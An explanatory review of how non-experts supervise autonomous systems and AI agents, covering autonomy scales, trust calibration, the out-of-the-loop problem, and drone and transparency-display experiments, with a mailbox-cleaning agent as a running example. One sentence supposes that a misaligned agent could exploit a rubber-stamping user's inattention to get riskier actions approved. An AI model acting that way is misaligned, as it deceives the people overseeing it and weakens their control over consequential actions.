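# Explaining autonomous systems to non-experts: what people need to know as they delegate more

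## What it means to delegate to a machine, and what a non-expert needs to know

Delegating to a machine means giving it a task, or decisions within a task, that a person would otherwise handle. Pilots and plant operators have done this for decades, usually after long training. Now people with no training do it too, when they ride in cars that steer themselves or use AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to do things like open web pages, send messages and delete files for their user. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, compare these cases by level of autonomy, meaning how much the machine decides and does before a person is next involved. What the person needs to know depends on that level.

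Clearing out a mailbox is a simple example. Suppose the owner has 12,000 old messages and wants most of them gone. The job can go several ways:

- The owner deletes by hand and the software only searches and sorts. About the software they need to know very little, mainly whether "archive" and "delete" do different things.
- The software lists messages it would delete and the owner ticks the ones to go. Now the owner needs to know what put a message on the list (nobody opened it for a year, say) and what sort of message the list tends to get wrong.
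- The software prepares a batch and stops to ask permission, which is an approval request. The owner needs to know whether one click covers forty messages or four thousand. They also need to know how reversible the deletion is, meaning whether they can undo it and at what cost.
- The software announces a batch and deletes it at six o'clock unless the owner objects. The owner needs to know about the deadline, and needs some reason to look before it passes.
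- The software clears the mailbox every night and keeps a log. The owner needs to have set limits beforehand and to know how to stop the whole thing. Weeks later, when an invoice is missing, they also need to suspect the software.

Near the top of the list, the owner needs facts about particular messages. Further down, they need to learn early how the software usually behaves and what its limits are, because nothing in the nightly routine prompts them to ask.

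### Tools and teammates

Researchers call the closer forms of delegation to a machine human-autonomy teaming. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, Schelble and colleagues, 2020), a review of 76 empirical studies, defines this as people and at least one autonomous agent working interdependently towards a shared goal, with the agent holding a role of its own. Under this definition, each side's work has to depend on the other's, and the agent needs some latitude to act without waiting for an instruction.

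Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish delegating to an autonomous system from using ordinary automation by comparing a wingman with an autopilot. A pilot sets a heading on the autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. But the pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone as wingman, although both machines make sophisticated decisions on which the pilot's life depends. The autopilot does one narrow thing that the pilot can check. The drone has to assess situations that nobody listed in advance, so the pilot wants to know whether it will assess threats as the pilot does and help when it matters. Lyons and colleagues concede that the difference is partly a matter of perception, since both machines run algorithms.

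O'Neill's team needed a clearer rule for which studies to count, and took it from an old scale. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later refined the idea in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The right-hand column below gives the review's grouping.

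| Step | What the machine does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Manual control |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Tool |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Tool |
| 4 | Suggests one | Tool |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Partial autonomy |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Partial autonomy |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | High autonomy |
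| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | High autonomy |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | High autonomy |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | High autonomy |

The review places the start of teaming at step 5 because from then on the machine proposes its own actions and can carry them out, so people are more likely to credit it with some agency. By this rule, the mailbox software that suggests deletions is a tool, but adding an "Approve" button makes it a potential teammate.

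It is less certain whether they really do. O'Neill acknowledges in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* that the studies did not always establish whether participants saw the agent as a team member, although the definition requires it. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) object to the scale in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*. In their view, it ranks the technology, overlooks the human side, is too coarse for complex work between people and machines, and leaves out the mutual support that makes a group a team. They also find the word "autonomy" ambiguous, because it can refer to the person, the machine or the relationship between them. The objection has some merit for a layperson, since the mailbox owner has no use for the word "teammate" but does need to know which step the software is on.

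The evidence in O'Neill's review of 76 articles is narrow. Seventy studies measured performance and 39 measured workload, while 24 measured trust and 23 measured awareness of the situation. Only six looked at shared mental models, which are team members' common expectations about the task and who will do what. All of the research took place in laboratories, and 57 of the articles used military or emergency simulations. The participants were mostly students in teams formed for the study, and their mistakes had few consequences. The review excluded physical robots. It links higher autonomy with better results overall, but a newer review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, finds that the benefit is uneven and depends on how people and machines share control.

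### A scale named after the user

The ten steps suit a single decision, but a mail agent makes thousands. It may also be at different steps for different parts of the job, reading and sorting mail freely but deleting it only with permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore distinguishes five roles the user can have over the whole task. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement.

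1. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent, can edit its output, and can take over at any moment.
3. A consultant gives preferences and expert knowledge to an agent that leads. The consultant can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way of taking over directly.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants a sign-off on something consequential.
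5. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. There is no other control.

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five user roles with the same request, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The third and fourth roles, consultant and approver, look similar on screen but differ substantially. When the user is a consultant, the agent asks what the final report should be like. When the user is an approver, the agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks for a yes or no. An approver who says no will see other formats, but one who says yes may never learn what they were. The same applies to the agent's plan, which it shows the approver without inviting comment.

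They leave several problems open at the approver level. Bored users may approve actions without reading them ("rubber stamping"). A misaligned agent, one that pursues ends other than its user's, might exploit that inattention to get riskier actions approved. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential. This is hard in a mailbox, because two unread messages from the same sender can be an advertisement and a final demand for payment.

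Their main claim is that developers choose how autonomous an agent is. A very capable agent can still stop before every action, and a simple one can run all day unsupervised. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but processes figures in the background without a break has high autonomy and low agency. A non-expert therefore needs to know both what the agent can access or change and when it will check with them. People who know one of these can easily assume they know the other.

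The term "consultant" needs care because it can refer to either the AI or the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's roles with an earlier scale. On that scale, the AI is the consultant at level 2 and responds only when a person calls on it. In Feng's scheme, the user is the consultant at level 3 and the agent leads.

Products already cover the whole range. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, also uses five levels of autonomy and rates chat agents at 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. It rates business agents at 1 to 2 while someone is designing them and at 3 to 5 once they are deployed, so the employee who sets one up may understand it far better than the colleagues who have to work with it afterward.

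### What supervision does to the supervisor

Parasuraman and colleagues argued in 2000 that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it. Someone who used to sort mail now supervises a sorting machine, a different job with its own demands. Berretta and colleagues list four conditions, taken from the US National Academies, under which people benefit from working with AI: they can understand and anticipate it, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its output, and control it.

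The first condition is largely a matter of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. The mailbox owner perceives that the agent has removed 300 messages from a folder of receipts, understands that it treats any receipt over a year old as junk, and foresees that it will reach last year's tax records in a few minutes. A progress bar helps only with the first level. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report largely about military operations, adds that each level has its own uncertainty. Data may be missing or out of date, the system may misclassify them, and a forecast may be wrong even when the classification is right. A well-known model of what a machine's display should show is based on the same three levels.

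Lyons and colleagues use "trust" to mean the willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects a good outcome. Calibrated trust matches the machine's reliability on the task at hand. That reliability can vary by task, so an email agent may be excellent at spotting newsletters but poor at recognising a contract. An owner who trusts the agent too much approves batches of deletions without reading them, while one who trusts it too little goes back to deleting by hand.

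Raising trust is therefore not a worthwhile goal in itself. The National Academies cite experiments in which explanations increased trust at the risk of over-reliance, in some cases even though the explanation contained no meaningful new information. The committee uses a model in which people base their trust on how a system makes them feel, whether it behaves and talks like a competent member of a familiar profession, and the reasoning behind its conclusions. The reasoning is the most informative of the three, but it takes time to follow and may be too hard for a typical user to understand. A layperson probably relies on the other two, which depend a good deal on how polished the system seems.

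People who supervise automation can lose the awareness and skill they need to step in when it fails, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. While the machine works well, they stop watching closely and stop practising, so when it fails they face an unfamiliar situation with weakened skills. After half a year of nightly cleaning, the mailbox owner may no longer know which bills arrive by email, and so can't notice when one is missing. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lists related problems: complacency, excessive trust, and "automation surprises", when the machine does something its supervisor did not expect. There is some evidence that showing people what a system is doing counters these effects. The National Academies cite a review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues that found significant support for this idea.

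### Seeing, explaining, and reading the model

"Showing people what a system is doing" can mean several things, which the literature often fails to distinguish. The National Academies separate two of them by time. Transparency is real-time information, usually on a standing display, about what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. An explanation comes after a decision and gives a particular person the reasons for a particular action. The committee thinks that when events move fast, people base their decisions on the display because they have no time to absorb a long explanation. Explanations then mostly help them understand the system better for next time. When there is more time, both can inform the decision.

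Interpretability belongs to the model, the mathematical core of the system, and concerns whether anyone can follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, write the relation to explanation as

E = I(L(R × F, T)).

For the mailbox, R is the set of past messages the software learned from, and F is their features, such as sender, age and whether anyone opened them. T is the label to predict, "keep" or "delete", and L is the learned procedure. The function I produces a representation of L's logic, and E is the understanding a person gets from it. Two people can understand the same representation differently, so a readable model does not guarantee a successful explanation. People can read a small decision tree directly (for example, "delete newsletters left unopened for a year"), but they need a second tool to describe a deep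 neural network.

Such a description can go wrong in two ways. It may be hard to understand, or it may be unfaithful, which means that its logic differs from the model's. Say the software deletes purely by age but displays the reason "you rarely read this sender". The owner understands the message perfectly and learns something false. Rosenfeld and Richardson reserve the word "justification" for an argument that a decision is right which need have no connection with how the system reached it. A language model can produce fluent reasons on request, and a non-expert has no easy way of telling a faithful account from a mere justification. (The two authors use "transparent" for a description that is both understandable and faithful, a stricter sense than the National Academies' and a common source of confusion.)

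An explanation can be useful without being complete. Rosenfeld and Richardson draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, for whom an explanation answers a question about why one thing happened and not another, and on Peter Achinstein, for whom it is an act of communication that needs to supply only what the recipient asked for. The mailbox owner wants to know why the agent deleted the plumber's quote and kept the pizza menu, and a full trace of the calculation would not answer that question.

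### Three ways of not being an expert

"Non-expert" here means a person without technical training in the system they use. Such a person may have either, both or neither of two other kinds of knowledge.

A person may lack knowledge of the technology, the task, or the particular system. The mailbox owner typically knows nothing about language models but knows their own mail better than anyone else, so they can quickly judge a proposed deletion if they see it. A patient who asks an agent to compare treatments is in a weaker position. They understand neither the software nor the medicine, so a plain-language account of the software's reasoning won't let them check the conclusion. Kong and colleagues capture part of this difference by distinguishing end users without specialised knowledge, who need simple explanations, from technically adept ones such as pilots, who want detail specific to their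 field.

Familiarity with the particular system is easier to overlook. Rosenfeld and Richardson name inexperience with a system as one reason to explain its choices, but experience can also go out of date. The National Academies warn that systems that learn will gradually stop matching their users' understanding of them. An update can do this overnight, without any visible sign, and leave an experienced user with as much to learn as a beginner.

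Students in a drone simulation stand in for military operators, who know the task well. The students usually start with none of the three kinds of knowledge and gain a little of two of them in an hour's training. They may be more like the ordinary buyer of a new agent, although the buyer gets no training and stands to lose something if the agent fails.

### Does handing over more mean needing to know less?

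Rosenfeld and Richardson propose that explanation ranges from not helpful to beneficial to critical, depending on the system's role. When a person fully controls a machine, such as a remotely operated robot, explanation is unnecessary because the machine is an extension of its operator. When a system supports a human decision, explanation is often critical because the person has to accept or reject advice and can't do that well without knowing the reasons for it. Explanation is also unnecessary when the machine has full control, "particularly if the reason for the decision is obvious". Their example is a recommendation based on a well-established method.

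This argument rests on plausibility, not experiment, and its weak point is that last step. An agent that deletes mail has full control, and its reasons are often not obvious. Rosenfeld and Richardson also accept that explanation is unnecessary where a bad result has no significant consequences, or where everyone already trusts the decision, but a lost contract fits neither case. Their list of reasons to explain includes safety and the suspicion of a mistake, and both still apply when the person stops deciding. So the proposal is fairly convincing for the lower and middle steps of the scale but leaves the top unsettled.

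Delegating more to a machine could either reduce or increase how much a person needs explained. It could reduce the need because the person has fewer decisions to make and each explanation takes attention. Some researchers cited by the National Academies make a related argument about military work. They argue that people under pressure will be too busy to review what an AI system is doing, so the explaining has to happen in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. Delegation could also increase the need, because the person sees less of the work and can't fill the gaps from their own experience. The National Academies' committee leans towards this second view for systems that learn, and expects the need for both transparency and explanation to grow.

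The two views lead to different products. On the first, an owner who hands over the whole mailbox needs a count of deleted messages and an off-switch. On the second, the owner needs to be told before the first night what the agent will treat as rubbish, what it will never touch and how long a deleted message stays recoverable, and told again whenever any of this changes.

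## A drone simulation run at four levels of autonomy

Keeping a task the same and varying only how much the machine does can show what changes as people delegate more. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) did this with a simulated military mission. One person supervised four drones over desert towns and had to find a road free of enemy soldiers for a supply convoy.

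The 41 participants were not professional operators. They were recruited through emails, flyers and social media posts, and their average age was 24. Of the group, 53.7% had no drone experience and another 29.3% had less than five hours. Nothing suggests that they knew military reconnaissance either. After a slideshow that typically took about ten minutes and a three-minute practice mission, each person flew four five-minute missions, one at each level of autonomy, in varying order.

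The drones steered themselves and photographed the soldiers they detected. In each mission, they missed two of the 26 targets and, at the levels where they labelled targets, mislabelled two of the other 24. The researchers had told participants to expect about 90% reliability.

### One soldier, four screens

Suppose a drone called Maverick photographs an enemy soldier and its software labels him as friendly. If no one corrects the label, a dangerous road may look safe.

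At the manual level this mistake can't happen, because Maverick offers no label. A notice appears in a list called "urgent". The participant opens it, studies the photograph, picks "enemy" from a menu and confirms. The notice then moves to a list called "solved".

At the advice level, the same notice includes a message that Maverick "thinks this is a FRIENDLY". The participant still has to pick a label from the menu, so the mistake takes effect only if they select "friendly".

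At the consent level, the approval request states that Maverick "marked" the soldier as friendly, and the menu is already set to friendly. The user can accept the mistake with one click but has to change the menu first to correct it.

At the veto level, Maverick labels the soldier and files the notice under "solved" before the participant does anything, leaving them no step to complete. To catch the mistake, they would have to open the solved list unprompted, pick out this entry, compare the photograph with the label and correct the label.

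The name "veto" is slightly misleading because these drones acted first and left the record open to correction, which is step 7 on the ten-step scale, not step 6. "Manual" is also inexact, since the drones flew and detected targets at every level. The levels differed in who classified the targets. The drones never gave a reason for a label, so a participant who doubted one had only the photograph to check it against.

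### Better scores for less effort

| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| Workload score | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |
| Stress score | 10.12 | 10.58 | 7.43 | 8.04 |
| Team effectiveness, rated 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The level of autonomy had a statistically significant effect on identification (F(2.41, 89.15) = 5.59, p = 0.003, η² = 0.13), workload (F(3, 111) = 5.08, p = 0.002, η² = 0.12) and stress (F(3, 111) = 9.79, p < 0.001, η² = 0.21). The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the level had no effect, and η² is roughly the share of the variation in scores that is associated with the level.

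Participants did significantly better on all three measures with consent or veto than with manual or advice. There was no significant difference between manual and advice, or between consent and veto. Stress rose slightly from consent to veto, and although this rise was not significant, Rebensky and colleagues suggest it happened because people disliked being responsible for choices they had not made.

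So suggestions alone gave participants no measurable relief. One participant said that with advice they still had to categorise every target, which took time. Participants also rated advice significantly less effective than manual (p = 0.03) and consent (p < 0.001), although the drones were equally accurate whenever they gave labels. The other differences in rated effectiveness were not significant.

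Identification improved by only a little over one target per mission, and the score combines the work of the person and the drones. If it counts all 26 targets, a participant who did nothing at the veto level would have scored about 85%, because the drones found and correctly labelled 22 without help. People scored roughly the same at the manual level, where they labelled every photograph themselves. A participant can therefore score well at the veto level while supervising the drones very little.

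### Mistakes left standing

The planted errors tested supervision more directly. As autonomy rose from advice to consent to veto, more participants left wrong labels uncorrected. Participants also found fewer of the overlooked soldiers at the veto level than at any other, including manual. Rebensky and colleagues attribute this to complacency. The task's layout may also explain part of it, since checking was optional extra work at the veto level.

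This result matters most to someone supervising an agent at home, but it is also the weakest statistically. Each mission contained only two errors of each kind, and the paper reports no significance tests for the corrections. Its discussion says that people caught errors best with consent, but in its results wrong labels were missed more often with consent than with advice. Four people chose the wrong road at the manual level and two at the veto level, but the paper doesn't test that difference either, so these numbers can't show that veto led to worse decisions.

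### Trust and coordination

Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between levels (F(3, 120) = 1.34, p = 0.262). The researchers also counted how often participants took photographs themselves, as a sign of distrust. This count varied between levels (F(3, 120) = 2.68, p = 0.039) and was highest with advice, but the overall test combining both measures was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

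The photograph count is hard to interpret. Participants knew that the drones would overlook about one target in ten, so taking extra photographs may have reflected calibrated trust rather than distrust. Taking them also required spare time, which people had less of at the manual level. Before the analysis, the researchers removed six people with extreme scores on trust or on manual photographs. Removing outliers is common practice, but here it may have excluded the people who trusted the drones far too much or far too little.

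Participants' ratings of how much the team actively coordinated its activities differed little across the four levels of autonomy. The averages ranged from 3.21 to 3.38 out of 4, and the paper reports no test of the differences. Between 10% and 20% of the answers were missing at each level, which happened with no other question. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that some participants did not feel any coordination was taking place, and that the drones still seemed more like tools than teammates.

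### What happens when the automation fails

Other experiments have also found that automation makes routine work easier but weakens supervision. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main attempt to combine the results, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies led by Onnasch, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" is degree of automation, and the "lumberjack effect" is the idea that, just as a taller tree falls harder, highly automated work goes better while the machine works and worse once it fails.

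The meta-analysis measured this with Kendall's τ, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. More automation was associated with better routine performance (τ = 0.51) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (τ = −0.34). Reported workload (τ = −0.24) and situation awareness (τ = −0.29) both tended to fall as automation increased, though the studies disagreed considerably on both. Of the 11 studies that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

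τ is calculated from rankings, so it measures how consistently the outcomes moved together, not how many more errors people made. Students took part in all but four of the studies, so the evidence is mostly about newcomers to the task.

The trade-off was much steeper in six studies that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also select or carry out an action. In those studies, τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over after a breakdown. The suggested reason is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation. Labelling a soldier is closer to analysis than to action, so the drone experiment doesn't fit this division neatly. But its results also changed once participants no longer had to produce their own answer.

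In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, describes an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is going on and less able to take over when they must. In the slides for a talk, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley attributes this to trust and poor monitoring, changes in the feedback people get, and the difference between actively processing information and passively receiving it.

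The drone experiment did not test this, because the drones were equally reliable throughout. They also made mistakes often enough to give participants a reason to keep watching. If Endsley is right, a mail agent that wrongly deletes one message in ten thousand is harder to supervise than one that gets one in ten wrong, although it is the better product.

### The dispute over expert crews

Some researchers doubt that the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the trade-off predicts that it should fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

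Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The automation guided crews through their procedures and never failed. The fault was in a valve in the simulated plant, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with that. The study did not measure routine performance for comparison. Its awareness test covered which readings were important, which an experienced operator may know without knowing their current values. In their own ratings, operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference.

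These objections are strong, especially the one about what failed, but they don't establish that the effect exists among experts. Wickens and colleagues call that question open and concede that the meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators in complex settings. In a 2018 exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from one may not carry over to the other at all.

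The dispute is about whether findings from novices on simple tasks extend to trained crews on complex ones. It matters less for non-experts, because somebody with a new software agent is much more like the novices than the crews.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* reviews 104 studies of people working with AI and finds no uniform benefit or harm from more autonomy. The outcome depends on how control is shared, how smoothly responsibility passes between the person and the AI, and whether the person can still follow the situation and feel that the work is theirs. It also depends on the stage of the work. In responding to cyberattacks, people accept more autonomy in the routine early phases than later, when actions have larger consequences. Only eight of the studies dealt mainly with autonomy, so the evidence on it is thin, and the review did not formally grade the studies' quality.

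Such findings suggest changing the level of autonomy during the work. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of automation that changes its level, either by itself or at the user's request. Compared with manual control or a fixed level, it reduced workload by about half a standard deviation (g ≈ 0.50). The gain on measures of safety, such as awareness and recovery from failure, was smaller and less certain (g ≈ 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). Unexpected switches could make matters worse, because people sometimes assumed the machine was in charge and failed to take over.

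### Why ease of use is a poor guide

Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, tested robots meant for people with severe paralysis. Their 30 participants were healthy adults who already knew how to serve a meal but had to learn an unfamiliar way of doing it. They worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, directing robots with their gaze and with imagined movements, which electrodes on the scalp picked up. They could cancel a wrong choice by clenching their jaw.

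At the lowest level, participants steered the robot by looking at direction zones on the screen. With shared autonomy they looked at a destination and the robot drove there, but they still selected each object and action. With full automation they only chose a food and a drink, and the robot did the rest.

Full automation had significantly lower workload and higher usability ratings than either alternative (p < 0.001 for each comparison). It was also much faster, averaging 151 seconds compared with 425 for shared autonomy. But pairs completed the task in only 10 of 15 trials with full automation, compared with 12 of 15 with shared autonomy and 2 of 15 at the lowest level. The difference between 10 and 12 is not significant. No fully automated trial ran out of time, so by the study's definition of failure, all five unsuccessful trials, a third of the total, ended with a wrong item on the table.

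This result was partly due to the study's design. In the fully automated mode, participants chose their meal only through scalp electrodes, and when there were two options, the software read the signals correctly just 59% of the time. With shared autonomy, people first picked out the object by eye, which limited the effect of a misreading. Douglas and colleagues therefore warn against generalizing their result to all full automation.

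People also do not always prefer the most automated option. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), an experiment in which people drilled together with a robot, errors fell with every increase in automation, but participants reported the best experience at a moderate level. They felt more in control with some assistance than with none, probably because the assistance made the drill do what they intended.

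Ratings like these measure how demanding the work felt. Much of the demand in supervising a machine comes from checking it, so a lower rating can mean either that checking became easier or that people stopped doing it. At the veto level of the drone experiment, participants reported the lowest average workload and many said they had more time to scan and monitor, but they caught the fewest errors.

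Catching an error takes several abilities that a usability questionnaire doesn't measure. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens lists what breaks down when automation fails: people don't notice the problem, don't understand it, or have lost the manual skill to fix it. They may also misjudge their own readiness. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study in which drivers using automation overestimated theirs. And people who miss an error don't know about it, so they will rate the system as though the error had never happened.

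## Displays that explain a plan before the operator accepts it

The drones in Rebensky's experiment gave no reasons for their labels. Other researchers have kept the approval step and varied how much the machine shows the operator about its proposal. Many of their experiments put one person in charge of several unmanned vehicles, and about half follow a 2014 model from the US Army Research Laboratory.

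*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes what a display has to show about a machine to support each of the three levels of situation awareness. For Level 1, the display shows what the machine is doing and proposes to do. For Level 2, it shows why, including the constraints the machine took into account. For Level 3, it shows what the machine predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecast is.

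### One plan at each level

Stowers and colleagues used a simulated base-defence task with a plan to search for a man. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the wording from an early version. The software proposes sending Hawk, a drone, and Panther, which travels by road.

- **Level 1.** A map shows where the two vehicles are and the routes they would take.
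- **Level 2.** A text explains that Hawk is the fastest aircraft, that Panther can avoid pedestrians, and that both are good at searching where visibility is poor.
- **Level 3, forecast.** Hawk should arrive first, and Panther should make good time on the base road.
- **Level 3, uncertainty.** Nobody knows how long the search will take. The plan assumes that it will be short.

If the operator knows that the man has already hidden from one patrol all night, the last line reveals a weak assumption that the map would not have shown. The operator can then reject the plan even though everything on the display is accurate.

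Chen and colleagues wanted such displays to calibrate operators' trust, not simply to raise it. Operators should then approve more of the plans that are right (correct acceptance) and refuse more of the plans that are wrong (correct rejection). A display that only makes operators more agreeable improves correct acceptance but worsens correct rejection.

They also thought that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposal and the expected outcome, not the reasons. The later experiments mostly added one kind of information on top of another, so they provide little evidence about whether leaving out the reasons works.

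### Better decisions about when to refuse

The best-known test is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* ("UxV" stands for unmanned vehicles of any kind). College students played the operator. Before each mission they received four messages, two relevant to the task. The software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Outside information, such as the commander's intentions or fresh intelligence, made the recommendation wrong in three of the eight missions.

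Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plan, such as searching a sector with a boat. The second added reasons, in a text box and a pie chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also marked uncertain information by making the relevant wedge or vehicle icon see-through and adding a line of text, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

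| Average result | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejection | 55% | 67% | 81% |

The first column follows from the gains of 11 and 12 percentage points that Bhaskara reports. Showing reasons significantly improved both rates, and then also showing uncertainty improved only the rate of correct rejection.

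A student who approved every recommendation would have been right in 62.5% of missions. Based on the averages in the table, students were right in only about 68% of missions when they saw the plan alone, about 80% when they also saw the reasons, and about 86% when they saw the reasons and the uncertainty.

Signal detection theory, which Chen and colleagues use to describe these decisions, separates the ability to tell good plans from bad ones from a general readiness to say yes. The usual measure of the ability is

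d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of good plans accepted, F is the share of bad plans accepted, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who can't tell the plans apart scores 0, however often they say yes. The averages above give a d′ of roughly 0.8 for the plan alone, 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty. So the students became better judges of the plans, and the gain did not come from their simply growing more suspicious.

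Response times and workload did not differ between the displays, although Chen and colleagues had expected more information to increase workload. The result for trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The questionnaire measured trust in the software to analyse information separately from trust in it to suggest decisions. Only the second kind of trust differed between displays. It was higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone, but the display that gave reasons without uncertainty did not differ significantly from either.

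The task made it easy for a good display to help. The software was wrong so often that the students had good reason to stay alert, and they had received the facts needed to catch its mistakes. The reasons on the screen were also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A language-model agent may give inaccurate reasons for a plausible but faulty plan.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a different layout, again with college students. Text and sliding bars below the map replaced most of the pie chart. Fuller displays again improved performance and the calibration of trust, without a significant increase in perceived workload. This time the students took longer to decide, probably because they had more to read. That delay is a real drawback for a soldier under attack, but it may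 be the display's most useful effect for someone about to delete four thousand emails.

Published descriptions of what Stowers's team compared differ. The study's abstract describes the plan alone, the plan with reasons, and the plan with reasons and uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 article by the model's developers, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, describes a series that began with reasons, then added forecasts, then uncertainty. The experiment separates uncertainty from forecasting, which Mercado's did not clearly do, only if the 2018 description is correct.

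### When uncertainty helps and when it confuses

Mercado's result is a good reason to tell people what the software doesn't know, but other studies have had mixed results. In the early version of Stowers's experiment, students correctly accepted the most plans when the display included uncertainty, yet they rated that display the least usable. The paper gave no significance tests for either finding. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) summarised two studies in which trust rose with transparency but stopped rising once the display included uncertainty.

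One series of experiments used a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while monitoring a display that used icons to show the robot's goals, main reason for acting and expected use of resources. Adding forecasts helped participants understand the robot's reasoning and predict what it would do. Adding uncertainty, shown as a faint halo around the icons, did not help further.

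Wright and colleagues tested a program that recommended route changes for a convoy. One version gave only the recommendation. A second added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also gave the age of that information, such as one hour. In the first experiment, participants knew about their original route but not about the alternative. Seeing the reason made them less complacent, and they accepted fewer wrong recommendations. But participants who also saw the age of the information behaved much like those given no reason, and both groups reported more trust than the group that made better decisions.

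A report's age indicates uncertainty only indirectly. If a fog report is an hour old, the fog may have lifted or thickened since, and the participant has to work out which. The display in Mercado's experiment showed what was uncertain and what it might affect. That difference probably explains part of the conflict, though nobody has isolated its effect. Similarly, a mailbox owner would know where to look after reading "I couldn't open 30 attachments, so some may be contracts", but not after reading "Last scanned on Tuesday".

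In Wright's second experiment, participants received information about both routes, and the program's reasons no longer helped them overall. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when the program gave its reasons, but no better or worse when it gave none.

### Answering, supervising and only watching

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields and sorted them by the operator's task.

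In six experiments, people responded to a system's proposals, as Mercado's students did. In three of them, transparency helped people accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and none found that it added to workload. The effect on speed was mixed. In one experiment, airline pilots checked the software's suggested landing sites less when the display was more transparent. The display may have already given them the information they needed, or it may have made them complacent, so less checking is not clearly a benefit.

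In another five studies, people supervised a machine and stepped in when necessary. Transparency tended to improve their awareness and performance, and in several cases it reduced their workload. For example, licensed nuclear operators responded faster to faults when displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment involved. In one of the exceptions, people guiding a simple robot through a maze reported more workload when it gave them more text to read.

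In the remaining six experiments, people only monitored the supply robot, a self-driving car or a simulated wingman. The displays had little clear benefit, though some participants understood the machine better. Only one of the six experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them.

In most of the monitoring experiments, participants could not intervene whatever they learned from the display, so there was no performance to measure. The evidence therefore doesn't show that explanations stop working once people hand over control.

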